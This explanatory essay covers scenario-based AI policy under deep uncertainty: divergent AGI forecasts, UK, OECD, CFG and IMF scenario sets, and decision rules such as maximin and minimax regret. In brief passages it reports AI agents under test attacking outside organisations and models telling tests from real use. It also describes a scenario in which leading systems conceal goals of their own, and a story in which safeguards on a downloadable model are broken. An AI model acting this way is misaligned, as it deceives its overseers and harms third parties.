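# Scenario-based AI policy under deep uncertainty

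## Why is AI policy made before the evidence is in?

Scenario-based policy is a way to make public decisions when nobody can forecast the future with confidence. A government describes several plausible futures, works out how each available measure would fare in each of them, and prefers a measure that does acceptably across the range to one that does best in a single future. Planners of water supply, transport and energy already work this way. Researchers now propose the same method for advanced AI, particularly transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some heads of AI companies expect systems as capable as people within one to four years, while other specialists expect them around mid-century or later. Governments have to write laws and fund agencies in the meantime.

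This predicament is called the evidence dilemma. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it arises because AI systems gain abilities faster than researchers can collect and assess evidence about the effects on society. The report is a survey of the science that grew out of the governments' 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. A government that acts early may get stuck with measures that do nothing or do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence leaves people exposed in the meantime.

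The first full edition, from January 2025, said that early measures might prove "ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could "even make mitigation impossible" if capabilities leapt ahead (quoted in Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*). The 2026 statement of the dilemma leaves out the sudden leap and the impossible mitigation, and adds that acting early could make things worse. This balances the two sides more evenly, but neither version estimates how likely either mistake is.

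The two editions of the *International AI Safety Report* show how quickly evidence about AI can become outdated. Writing on the first ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out the following month, OpenAI shared test results for its model o3, and Bengio (2025) had to add a note that the model had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning, which he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. The second edition covers evidence published before December 2025, so it does not include the incidents of summer 2026 in which AI agents under test attacked outside organisations.

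### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

"We don't know" can describe several conditions that call for different tools. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight drew the first distinction, between risk and uncertainty. Under risk, the decision-maker knows the probabilities or can estimate them from many similar cases. An insurer with 100,000 drivers cannot tell who will crash this year but has a good idea how many will. Some AI policy decisions are similar. A tax office that has used the same system to sort a million forms, and checked a sample, knows the error rate and can budget for the mistakes. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough for decisions of this kind.

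Under uncertainty in Knight's sense, people can list the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for assigning them probabilities. Someone who opens the first restaurant of its kind in a small town knows that it will thrive, scrape by or close, but has no similar restaurants from which to estimate the odds. In 1937, John Maynard Keynes gave the example of the price of copper twenty years ahead and wrote of such matters that "we simply do not know". AI's effect on computer security is uncertain in this way. It may help attackers or defenders more, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which.

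Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND, an American policy research organisation, gave deep uncertainty its usual definition in 2003. It exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how actions lead to outcomes, how probable the outcomes are, or how to value them. For example, a coastal town might want a sea wall to last eighty years, but its engineers use rival models of how fast the ice sheets will melt, and its residents cannot agree whether the harbour or the marsh is worth saving.

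The AI counterpart is the question of what happens once AI systems can do most of the work of AI research. In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) set out three positions. The first is that progress speeds up gradually and visibly, giving governments years to respond. The second is that a feedback loop inside a laboratory compresses years of progress into months or weeks, before the outside world notices much. The third is that shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight hold progress back for a decade or more. These positions describe competing mechanisms, so a regulator who averaged their dates would get one that fits none of them. Watching and then adjusting looks sensible under the first position but could come too late under the second.

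Some writers think even this description is too hopeful. In *Radical Uncertainty and Artificial Intelligence*, a student commentary on policy in New Zealand, Bun (2023) calls radical uncertainty the most significant challenge that AI poses. The term comes from John Kay and Mervyn King and describes situations in which nobody can know the possible outcomes at all. For much of AI policy, that description overstates how little we know. Engineered pathogens and mass unemployment are already widely recognized as possible outcomes, though people disagree about how likely they are and how they would come about. Still, Bun's argument is a valid warning that any list of possible outcomes may be incomplete.

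### How far apart the forecasts lie

Most public forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is roughly AI that matches people across most cognitive work. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and also polls superforecasters, people with a strong record on shorter-term forecasts. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80 percent chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among the superforecasters.

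The AI Futures Project, a small group that writes scenarios and models the speed of AI progress, forecasts far earlier dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for a milestone called the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. A later update shortened the group's timelines slightly again and reported somewhat more confidence in them. Forecasts on Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many volunteers, fall in between. Sarma and colleagues report that its median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. As of July 2026, Metaculus's own list of AGI questions gives October 2032 for the "first general AI system" and August 2028 for a "weakly general" one.

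The gap between mid-2028 and 2050 is about twenty-two years, or four to five parliaments. Much of it comes from differences in what is being forecast. The automated coder arrives when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, which could happen while the company still employs plenty of engineers. The institute's panel had to imagine AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Metaculus has to settle its questions by criteria that someone can check, which narrows the target and probably makes the forecast dates earlier.

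Forecasters also differ over which stage they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is widely used in products; and when it measurably affects the economy or national security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

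Forecasts of AI progress can depend heavily on how the question is worded. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For "full automation of labor" it was 2116. Sarma and colleagues attribute the 69-year gap partly to the extra time that economic deployment takes, but they also list it among the effects of question framing. To the extent that framing explains the gap, it reflects the survey's wording more than researchers' expectations about the future. Even when the definition stays the same, different framings can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

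Experts still disagree when they all answer the same question. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) put identical questions to its experts and split the variation in their answers into two parts. About half came from disagreement between the experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, measured by the width of the range he or she gave. A minister who consulted only one expert would therefore still face that expert's uncertainty. When asked whether AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, the experts gave a median probability of 60 percent, but a quarter of them gave at least 81 percent and another quarter gave 30 percent or less.

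More measurement does not remove the disagreement either. METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025) reports a small pilot survey whose starting point was that people can accept the same measurement of AI's ability to do AI research and still differ widely over what follows from it. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to describe several hypothetical results to 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters. They then asked how fast AI would progress, and how it would affect society, if those results came in.

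Forecasters also can't always be ranked as simply "early" or "late". In a comment on the forum copy of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster first placed himself between the project's two main authors. After going through his own numbers, he moved towards slightly longer timelines, close to those of Eli Lifland, the less aggressive of the two. However, he expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did, and AI that matches or outdoes top human experts later. He added that his views were evidently not that stable.

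These results do not show what share of the twenty-two-year gap is due to definitions. Definitions alone can produce a gap that large, but a large gap remains even after they are fixed.

### Which signals can carry weight

If the dates are this loose, policymakers need to know what is firmer. Sarma and colleagues grade six kinds of signal that people commonly cite in strategic debates:

| Signal | Robustness | Main limitation |
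|---|---|---|
| Computing power available for training | High | Capability needs it, but needs other things too |
| Capital investment | High | Markets can be irrational, and bubbles happen |
| Movement of forecasts towards earlier dates | High | Definitions vary, and the pools of forecasters are biased |
| Scaling laws | Medium | They may fail if methods or tests change |
| Specific dates | Low | No track record, and small changes in assumptions move the answer a long way |
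| Economic effects | Low | No consensus across disciplines, and the speed of adoption is unclear |

Scaling laws are observed regularities in which a model's performance improves at a predictable rate as developers add data and computing power. They have held over several orders of magnitude, but that does not guarantee they will hold over the next one. The best-known attempt to predict when advanced AI will arrive shows why such dates deserve little confidence. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power would match the human brain and when developers could afford it, and arrived at a median of around 2050. Later analysts put newer trend data into a similar model and got about 2030. Estimates of the brain's computing capacity differ by orders of magnitude, and modest changes in them shift the result by decades.

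The "robustness" grades measure how consistent a signal is and how independent its sources are, not how well it predicts. Two of the high grades look generous on independence, given the RAND study's own account of the field. The companies that invest the most also make the boldest claims about timelines, so their spending and predictions reinforce each other, and a firm may spend heavily only because it fears that a rival will get there first. Forecasters share social networks and incentives, which can lead many of them to make the same error.

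Forecasts have also moved less smoothly than one word in a table suggests. In late 2025 Kokotajlo moved his forecast from about 2027 to about 2030, and a few months later he was shortening his timelines again. The drift towards earlier dates is clear over five years but may not be over six months. Large language models from three AI companies wrote most of the RAND study's text, which the human researchers directed, checked and revised, and the study is not presented as a systematic review, so its table is best taken as informed judgement.

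A government can still base policy on the evidence that resources for AI are growing fast and that informed people now expect AGI sooner than they used to. A policy that works only if AGI arrives by a stated year relies on the weakest evidence in the table.

### Where the evidence is thick and where it is thin

The evidence on AI risk differs greatly from one harm to the next. Criminals already use AI-generated content for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images. Bengio and colleagues consider these harms well documented but note that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited. In cybersecurity, companies have reported criminal and state-associated groups using AI tools, and in one competition an AI agent identified 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

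In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices build biological weapons. Such results are a reason for concern, but they are much weaker evidence than a documented attack, and it is still unclear how far the need for materials and equipment would stop a novice. The evidence that humans could lose control of AI systems comes mainly from laboratory studies, modelling and theory. Early data on jobs show no effect on total employment, but some signs of falling demand for early-career workers in a few exposed occupations, such as writing.

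A harm can move from conjectural to documented within months. In June 2025 Bommasani and colleagues, following the first edition of the Safety Report, listed scams, bias, unreliable output and privacy violations among the risks with clear evidence of harm. They put AI-enabled hacking among the risks for which evidence was "unclear but growing", along with biological attacks, large-scale effects on labour and loss of control. Eight months later Bengio and colleagues named cybersecurity as an area with robust evidence. Waiting did help to settle the question, but much of the evidence came from the activity of real attackers, and waiting for evidence of that kind is a bad approach when the harm cannot be undone.

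Bommasani and colleagues report that some experts think the risks in the second group are decades away, while others think they could cause harm on the scale of whole societies within months. Both camps have the same partial evidence, but they disagree about how to interpret a model's skill at, say, scientific reasoning and how much such a skill adds to the danger.

### Why more data may not settle the matter in time

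A few more years of observation will probably not separate good forecasts of AGI from bad ones, because testing a forecaster requires many resolved cases. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 percent of the events to which she gives a 70 percent chance happen. With twenty such events, luck alone will typically shift the share that happen by about ten percentage points in either direction. Even twenty cases can therefore barely distinguish a well-calibrated forecaster from one whose "70 percent" events happen only half the time. The arrival of AGI would be a single, unprecedented event that has not happened, so there are no resolved cases with which to test forecasts of it.

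Researchers have looked for substitutes, with poor results. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed 95 past predictions about AI timelines and could not distinguish the experts' predictions from those of non-experts, or from predictions that had already failed. Superforecasters have good records on short-term, well-specified questions, but Sarma and colleagues point out that this skill may not carry over to a vague question about a distant event. AI researchers know the technology but have no special training in forecasting, while superforecasters usually lack expertise in AI. The two groups spent months debating the risks from AI, including the chance of human extinction, and still disagreed substantially at the end. There is no empirical basis for deciding which group's judgment should count for more.

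New data can even leave a forecaster less sure than before. A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of evidence should narrow its forecast for the automated coder. The project answered that it should on average, but that the uncertainty "could easily go up". This can happen because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. Suppose a forecaster spreads 80 percent of her probability evenly over the years 2028 to 2030 and the other 20 percent evenly over 2031 to 2060. The middle half of her forecast then covers about two years. If the automated coder has not arrived by the end of 2030, only the tail is left, and its middle half covers fifteen years.

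Some of the data that arrive will fit opposing theories. After factories began to install electric power, two to four decades passed before productivity rose across American manufacturing. If national statistics show little effect from AI over the next ten years, sceptics will take that as confirmation, and those who expect a transformation will answer that electricity looked the same at that stage. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the field may lack shared standards for what counts as evidence, in which case more data would not be enough to settle the argument.

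The most informative data are also hard for governments to get. The best early sign of a sudden acceleration is probably the share of AI research that AI systems already do themselves, but the records that would show it are held by a handful of companies with commercial reasons to keep them private. Outsiders can test the models, but Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss a dangerous ability until after release. Forecasts can also affect the events they predict. A prediction of early AGI may speed its arrival by attracting money and talent, or delay it by alarming regulators. It is then hard to tell whether a forecast failed because it was wrong or because people acted on it.

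Evidence is still useful, and on some questions it has come in within months. But the last chance to make a useful decision may come before the experts agree, and nobody knows when either will happen. Sarma and colleagues compare the situation to that of defence planners, who argue about how likely a war over Taiwan is but prepare for one anyway.

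## How are AI scenarios built, and what do they claim?

Scenario planning began in the 1950s, when Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote detailed accounts of how a nuclear war might start, spread and end. No two countries had ever exchanged nuclear strikes, so he had no past cases from which to estimate probabilities. His accounts gave officials specific questions to debate, such as how a country would recover after losing several cities.

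Pierre Wack brought the method into business at the oil company Shell. According to his 1985 account in the Harvard Business Review, Shell's managers learned little from his team's early scenarios, which set out several oil prices and growth rates, because they already knew that prices were uncertain. Wack then examined the managers' assumption that oil would stay cheap and plentiful. His team listed what would have to happen for that to be true, including huge new discoveries and producing countries willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and found that it required several very unlikely things to happen at once. In the winter of 1973–74 the price of oil roughly quadrupled, and Wack credited the scenarios with preparing Shell for it. He was describing his own team's success, so this is weak evidence that scenarios work in general.

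Wack also separated open questions from events already under way. If heavy rain has fallen on the upper Ganges, he wrote, towns downstream will flood within days. A planner should include the flood in every scenario and vary only the open questions.

### How the UK government built its scenarios

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) advises ministers on scientific evidence. In 2023 it applied the method to AI, working quickly to have results ready for the Bletchley Park summit. Its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) describes how the team worked, with help from more than 70 experts in industry, universities and government.

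The team first listed 27 factors that would matter for AI by 2030 and that nobody could predict, such as whether AI systems would improve themselves, who would own them and how much conflict there would be in the world. It then grouped these into five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both very important and very uncertain: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics.

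For each of the five factors, the team described two extreme but plausible outcomes. At the low end of capability, AI improved gradually and only responded to requests under human oversight. At the high end, an early form of AGI acted without human input, improved itself and set its own goals. GO-Science admitted that using two outcomes per factor was an "unrealistically binary simplification", but this limited the combinations to 32 possible worlds (2⁵).

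To narrow these down, the team used morphological analysis, a technique that the astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed in the 1940s for problems with many interacting parts. The analyst takes the outcomes two at a time and asks whether they could exist together, rather than judging each of the 32 worlds as a whole. Five factors form ten pairs, and each pair has four combinations of outcomes, so there are 40 such questions.

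If the experts decide that self-improving AGI could not coexist with low use of AI, that one decision removes eight of the 32 worlds, because the other three factors can still go either way. Three such decisions can remove more than half. The checks left GO-Science with 13 worlds, and the experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and interesting. The writers put the detail back last, with a story of how each world came about between 2023 and 2030. In one, AI Disappoints, progress is slower than expected and investors look elsewhere. In another, Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, one system may have become so general that nobody can test it across all its uses.

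By 2026, AI systems had become agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, so the low end of this grid's capability scale no longer described a possible 2030. Sixteen of the original 32 worlds were set at that low end.

GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), published in June, updated the set. It used six critical uncertainties because it separated job losses from the use of AI. A country can use AI everywhere and still keep most people in work, which the old grid could not show. The update also placed each uncertainty on a five-point scale instead of using two extremes. A score of 1 on capability still means systems much better than those of 2026.

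Six scales of five points allow 15,625 combinations, far too many to compare by hand. The team carried over many themes from the earlier scenarios, rewrote all the narratives and ended with five again:

- **Slow Burn:** progress slows after 2028, employers give AI limited autonomy, and job losses stay within certain roles and sectors.
- **Open Frontier:** progress also slows, but models that anyone can download come close to the best private ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders.
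- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most tasks of a remote worker, people stay involved in most decisions, and the economy booms.
- **Transformation Economy:** AI has similar abilities, but companies replace large numbers of office workers and most of the profits go abroad.
- **Take-Off:** AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, and the leading systems conceal goals of their own.

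The first two scenarios show why it helps to vary several factors. Both score 1 on capability, but Slow Burn scores 4 on security and Open Frontier only 2. A regulator who tracked only the capabilities of the best models would treat them as the same scenario and be badly prepared for one of them.

### Why UK policy is missing from the scenarios

Both sets of scenarios assume that the UK government introduces no new AI policy, so ministers can use them to test proposals. For example, to judge whether a retraining scheme would help in Transformation Economy, ministers need to compare that world with and without the scheme. If the scenario already included a successful scheme, few displaced workers would be left to retrain, and the ministers' proposal would look pointless.

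All five scenarios assume that the government adds nothing to its existing policy, though GO-Science's 2024 report called it "implausible" that the government would do nothing before 2030 to steer towards a better future. The scenarios therefore make sense only as conditional statements about what could happen without new policy, not as descriptions of what will happen.

Most of the experts consulted in 2023 thought that a good outcome would require government action, so the team left out every largely benign future. All five resulting scenarios were therefore troubled by design, which is not evidence that trouble is coming. The 2026 team added Augmented Growth to give a more balanced picture, but it also says that better futures are possible with the right intervention.

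In the scenarios, only the UK government has to refrain from acting. Other governments act throughout, which causes a difficulty in one scenario, Augmented Growth, where allied countries agree on shared safety standards. The UK would presumably be one of those allies, and it could hardly join without a decision by its own government. Officials who want to test a British proposal for international standards will therefore find part of it already carried out in that scenario.

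Leaving out national policy works reasonably well for a medium-sized country that does not control the leading AI companies, but it would work much less well for the United States. In Take-Off, the US controls access to the most powerful systems and is in an arms race with China, so omitting American policy would remove one of the main causes of the outcome.

### What other scenario sets vary

Three other recent sets of scenarios start from different questions. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) examines how far AI's abilities might advance. It is a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies. *The future of AI*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, presents five futures with two endings each. The International Monetary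 Fund (IMF) asked what rapid progress would do to economies and public finances. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) reports on a December 2025 workshop where about 50 economists and AI specialists worked through two paths.

| Scenario set | What varies | What stays fixed | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| GO-Science | Six factors, from capability to global cooperation | UK policy | A halt at today's level of capability |
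| Hobbs and colleagues | Speed of progress in capability | The relative pace of different abilities | Effects on jobs, security and the economy |
| CFG | Nine yes-or-no factors, including a treaty | A set of combinations ruled out in advance | Powerful downloadable models without large-scale misuse |
| Barhoumi and colleagues | Speed and breadth of adoption | Rapid progress in capability | Slow or stalled progress |

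The OECD's four trajectories are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues describe each with scores from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, such as language, problem solving and physical manipulation, where 5 is roughly human level. The best systems of late 2024 scored 2 or 3 on all nine. If progress stalls, the scores are the same in 2030. If it accelerates, they reach 5 on every ability except physical manipulation and robotics, which reach 4. Because real progress might be more uneven, each trajectory has two variants, Forgetful AI and Digital-Only AI. In the Digital-Only variant, systems remain poor at physical tasks.

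The paper also gives arguments for and against each trajectory. Progress might stall because bigger models bring smaller gains, though the models would still improve. Progress might accelerate because AI systems already help to write the software for their successors. However, in one randomised trial, experienced developers worked about 20 percent slower with AI tools, though they believed they were faster.

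Small assumptions can make a large difference to such a trajectory. To quantify the Progress Accelerates scenario, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that each doubling in the length of task AI systems can complete takes 10 percent less time than the one before. Historically, that length doubled every seven months for software tasks. If that pace continued from late 2025, it would double about eight times by mid-2030, and AI systems could complete tasks roughly 250 times as long. With the 10 percent speed-up, it would double more than fifteen times, and they could complete tasks tens of thousands of times as long.

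One of the paper's figures was already out of date when it was published in February 2026. The Progress Stalls scenario assumes that the length of tasks AI systems can complete will level off at double what it was at the time of writing. In software, that meant tasks that take an expert four hours, with systems succeeding half the time. By publication, METR's estimate for the best models had reached 12 hours, according to GO-Science. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level than the paper describes.

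The Centre for Future Generations also used morphological analysis, with a bigger grid. It started with 25 factors and kept the nine that seemed most independent of one another. Each was a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold. Nine questions give 512 combinations. The team discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy, sorted the rest into about ten groups, and revised the resulting stories with help from 20 outside experts.

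These three grounds for removal are very different, and CFG is unusually open about how it applied them. It dropped futures in which powerful downloadable models exist without large-scale misuse because misuse matters more to policymakers, "not because it is unlikely". It also dropped futures with a US–Chinese arms race but no automated AI research, which it considered unrealistic. This second judgement is open to challenge. Governments act on what they expect, so two rivals could each spend billions on a capability that neither achieves.

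Another rule, meant to remove a contradiction, excludes worlds without a treaty in which one developer leads everyone by at least a year while the American lead over China is less than a year. Those two conditions conflict only if the leading developer is American, so the rule also removes a future in which China is far ahead.

Unlike the UK set, the Brussels scenarios have government action built into them. One of the nine questions is whether at least twenty countries and regions sign a binding agreement to restrict advanced AI. In the ending called Decentralised Mayhem, a research collective breaks the safeguards on a downloadable model, and unrestricted versions soon circulate online. Hackers use them for a wave of cyberattacks, and in 2028 the US, the EU and China ban the open publication of large models. The story is useful for seeing how a crisis might produce a law, but it is a poor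 test of whether such a ban would work unless the tester first removes the ban or moves it to an earlier date.

The IMF workshop handled this problem by discussing two possible paths for AI in two separate sessions. In the first, participants worked out the effects of each path if policy did not change, and in the second they discussed what governments could do. Both paths assume that by the early 2030s AI can do a wide range of cognitive and manual tasks. On the "baseline" path, regulation, public resistance, and shortages of skills and infrastructure slow its adoption. On the "runaway" path, companies adopt it quickly across the whole economy.

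The two paths lead to different problems. With slow adoption, licences and unions protect older workers, so the losses fall mainly on the young, some of whom stop looking for work. With fast adoption, participants expected job losses large enough to make households default on their debts and put banks under pressure. Barhoumi and colleagues can attribute these differences to adoption because AI capability is the same on both paths, but the exercise offers no guidance if AI proves less capable than assumed.

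In a working paper for the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) vary AI capability, which the IMF held fixed. They feed three paths of capability into an economic model. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and a tenth of a point to unemployment. In the extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work, and growth rises to 15 percent a year.

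A government can use one set of scenarios to fill gaps in another. The UK scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will also be more widely used, but GO-Science lists this as a limitation and says that high capability could coexist with low adoption. The IMF's baseline path describes that combination. The Progress Stalls scenario adds a halt in progress, which the UK set lacks. Even combined sets do not cover every future, and Hobbs and colleagues say that their list is incomplete.

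### What someone claims by offering a scenario

A forecast that gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving by 2030 states how likely an event is. A scenario makes a weaker claim, that events could take a certain course and that certain consequences would follow if they did. The 15 percent growth rate is a claim of this weaker kind. An economist can check whether it follows from the model, and whether the model is any good, without having an opinion on whether AI will do half of all cognitive work by 2030.

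Numbers in a scenario therefore need careful reading. CFG publishes yearly figures for the computing power used in the largest training runs, which initially grows 2.5-fold a year in its Plateau scenario and 3.5-fold in Take-off. CFG chose these rates to match the stories, so they help readers compare the scenarios but are not evidence that any of them will happen.

Every detail added to a scenario makes it less likely, so it makes little sense to ask how probable a whole scenario is. Slow Burn, for example, combines a slowdown in AI progress after 2028 with a market correction that year, successful cyber defence and populist campaigns against AI. This combination is much less likely than a slowdown by 2030 alone, which may have a fair chance. The same holds for AI 2027, the AI Futures Project's detailed story of rapid progress. Probabilities are more useful for broad classes of futures,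 such as "progress slows", than for the stories written to illustrate them.

The UK scenarios also can't logically be given percentages as they stand. Probabilities add up to 100 percent only when the options cover everything that could happen and do not overlap. GO-Science says that its scenarios can overlap, that one can turn into another, and that the real future will contain elements of each. Anyone who wants to assign percentages would first have to redefine the scenarios so that they don't overlap, and add a category for all other outcomes.

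For the same reason, the number of scenarios that share an outcome is not evidence of how likely that outcome is. AI displaces many workers in three of the five UK scenarios, but this does not mean that the chance of mass displacement is 60 percent. The experts in 2023 voted for a varied set of scenarios. If they had kept two versions of a slowdown and dropped one of the others, the count would be different even though the chance of mass displacement was the same.

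A scenario can still be wrong if its parts contradict one another, if its consequences do not follow from its assumptions, or if events overtake it, as they did the low end of the 2023 capability scale. But it is not wrong just because the future turns out differently. This makes scenarios harder to discredit than forecasts, which is a reason to examine their assumptions closely before using them.

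### Can "plausible" be kept free of probability?

Researchers who study the future commonly distinguish four kinds of future, and GO-Science uses the same terms. A future is *possible* if no law of nature or logic rules it out. It is *plausible* if it could happen given current knowledge of how the world works, and *probable* if it is likely to happen. A *preferred* future is one that somebody wants.

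It is possible, but hardly plausible, that a hobbyist will discover next month how to make a home computer outthink every scientist alive. A halt in AI progress is plausible according to the OECD paper, but the experts whom Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly expected progress to slow or continue, so they saw those two futures as the probable ones. A preferred future depends on people's values and may be likely or very unlikely. Planners can choose one and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. GO-Science recommended this exercise, known as backcasting, in its 2024 report, alongside the testing of policies.

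The distinction between plausible and probable is the hardest to maintain. None of the four organisations gives numerical likelihoods for its scenarios. CFG considered doing so but decided against it because it wanted policymakers to think about each future and the decisions leading to it, rather than about which was most likely. This concern is sensible, because a minister who hears that one scenario has a 50 percent chance and another 5 percent may plan for the first and forget the second, even if the second is far more harmful.

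A scenario can also be plausible because its mechanism makes sense, even if its probability is unknown. An electrician can see that a badly wired socket could start a fire without knowing how often such sockets do. Similarly, an AI researcher can explain how a shortage of data might stop progress without knowing how likely that is. Experts who disagree about probabilities may still agree that a mechanism makes sense.

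But calling a scenario plausible still involves a judgement of probability. In its 2024 report, GO-Science defined a plausible scenario as one that the experts it spoke to "generally felt" could happen, given the bounds of uncertainty. An expert who put the chance of a scenario at one in a billion would surely say that it couldn't happen. So each expert has a probability below which they no longer consider a future plausible. That threshold may be 5 percent for one expert and 0.1 percent for another, and nobody asked them what it was. Even Wack's argument at Shell depended on likelihood, since he persuaded managers to doubt that oil would stay cheap by showing how improbable the necessary conditions were.

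Organisations also reintroduce judgements of likelihood when they describe their scenarios. The IMF workshop concluded that policymakers cannot assume a single "baseline" future for AI, yet one of its two paths is called the baseline. In April 2026 remarks reported by News Ghana, Bo Li, the IMF's deputy managing director, urged governments not to lock their policy into one view of how fast AI will spread, but he also described some important risks as "tail for now", meaning currently improbable.

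The UK report has a similar problem. GO-Science writes in the key findings that the market for the most advanced AI is "expected to remain highly concentrated" towards 2030, but in the Open Frontier scenario many companies and countries compete at the front. An official who reads the findings first will reasonably conclude that Open Frontier is less likely than the other scenarios and needs less attention. A scenario report can include forecasts, just as all of Wack's scenarios included the flood on the Ganges. But a forecast that contradicts one of the scenarios ranks that scenario as less likely than the others, and the report should make that ranking explicit.

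"Plausible" is therefore best understood as "probable enough to be worth preparing for". This definition sets a minimum probability without ranking the futures above it. The minimum should be lower for a catastrophe than for a nuisance, since people insure their houses against fires that they don't expect. Scenario teams could easily make the minimum explicit by asking their experts for a rough threshold. They could, for example, leave out any broad class of futures that most of the experts put below 1 percent. Readers would then know what "plausible" meant, and nobody would have to agree on which future was most likely.

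## How can a policy be chosen when the probabilities are disputed?

If a government knew the probability of each future, it could choose the policy with the smallest expected loss, which is the average of a policy's losses across the futures, weighted by their probabilities. When experts dispute the probabilities, their figures give different expected losses and may lead to different choices. Statisticians, economists and philosophers have therefore proposed rules for choosing without agreed probabilities, but these rules can also lead to different choices.

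A small invented example shows how. Suppose a government considers three futures, in which AI progress over the next ten years is slow, continues at its recent pace or is rapid. It has three possible policies. Under Wait, it makes no new rules until AI has done serious harm. Under Prepare, it pays for tests of new models, makes companies report incidents and draws up emergency plans. Under Restrict, it forbids companies to train systems above a certain level of capability. The policies bring these losses:

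| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Prepare | 5 | 10 | 45 |
| Restrict | 30 | 25 | 20 |

The losses include missed benefits as well as harms. Restrict loses 30 under slow progress because it keeps useful products off the market to prevent dangers that never appear. Prepare loses only 5 under slow progress, which is the cost of employing inspectors who have little to inspect. If the table left out missed benefits, Restrict would appear to lose almost nothing.

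The example assumes that everyone agrees on the losses, although under deep uncertainty people can dispute those too. It also assumes that the government's choice does not affect the pace of AI progress, which is more realistic for a medium-sized country than for the United States. In the formulas below, L(a, s) is the loss from policy a in future s.

### Minimising the worst loss

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed comparing options by their worst possible results. Sniedovich writes in *Wald's Mighty Maximin* that this rule has since played a vital role in many disciplines. For each policy a, the government finds the largest loss across all futures, maxₛ L(a, s), and then chooses the policy with the smallest maximum. The worst losses are 100 for Wait, 45 for Prepare and 30 for Restrict, so the government chooses Restrict.

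The government needs only a ranking of the worst cases for this, not probabilities or exact losses. But Prepare does worst if progress is rapid and Restrict does worst if progress is slow, so the government is comparing the policies in different futures, although only one of those futures will happen. A minister can follow the rule without expecting the worst, but has to act as though each policy will face the future in which it does worst.

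The rule also gives full weight to every future on the list, however unlikely. Suppose the scenario team adds a fourth future, in which strict limits drive developers to a country with weak security. In that future, Wait loses 10, Prepare 15 and Restrict 60. Restrict's worst loss is now 60, so the government switches to Prepare, even if the team gives the new future a one-in-a-thousand chance. The decision then depends on how unlikely a future has to be before the team leaves it out. John Rawls, the political philosopher most closely associated with worst-case reasoning, accepted it only under special conditions.

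The economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise that also counts the best case. The government picks a weight w between 0 and 1, multiplies each policy's largest loss by w and its smallest loss by 1 − w, adds the two, and chooses the policy with the lowest total. In the example, a weight above one half leads to Restrict, a weight between one twelfth and one half leads to Prepare, and a weight below one twelfth leads to Wait. Losses in the middle future do not affect the choice. The weight reflects how pessimistic the government wants to be, so two ministers who have read the same evidence can choose different policies.

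### Minimising the greatest regret

In 1951 the statistician Leonard Savage suggested comparing each policy with the best available policy for the future that occurs. The regret of policy a in future s is R(a, s) = L(a, s) − M(s), where L(a, s) is the policy's loss in that future and M(s) is the smallest loss that any available policy would produce in it. The government chooses the policy whose greatest regret, maxₛ R(a, s), is smallest.

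| Policy | Slow progress | Continued progress | Rapid progress | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10 | 80 | 80 |
| Prepare | 5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Restrict | 30 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

The preferred policy is now Prepare. If progress is rapid, the country loses 45 under Prepare but would have lost 20 under the best policy, so the regret is 25. Restrict has a greatest regret of 30, because under slow progress the government could have avoided the entire loss by waiting.

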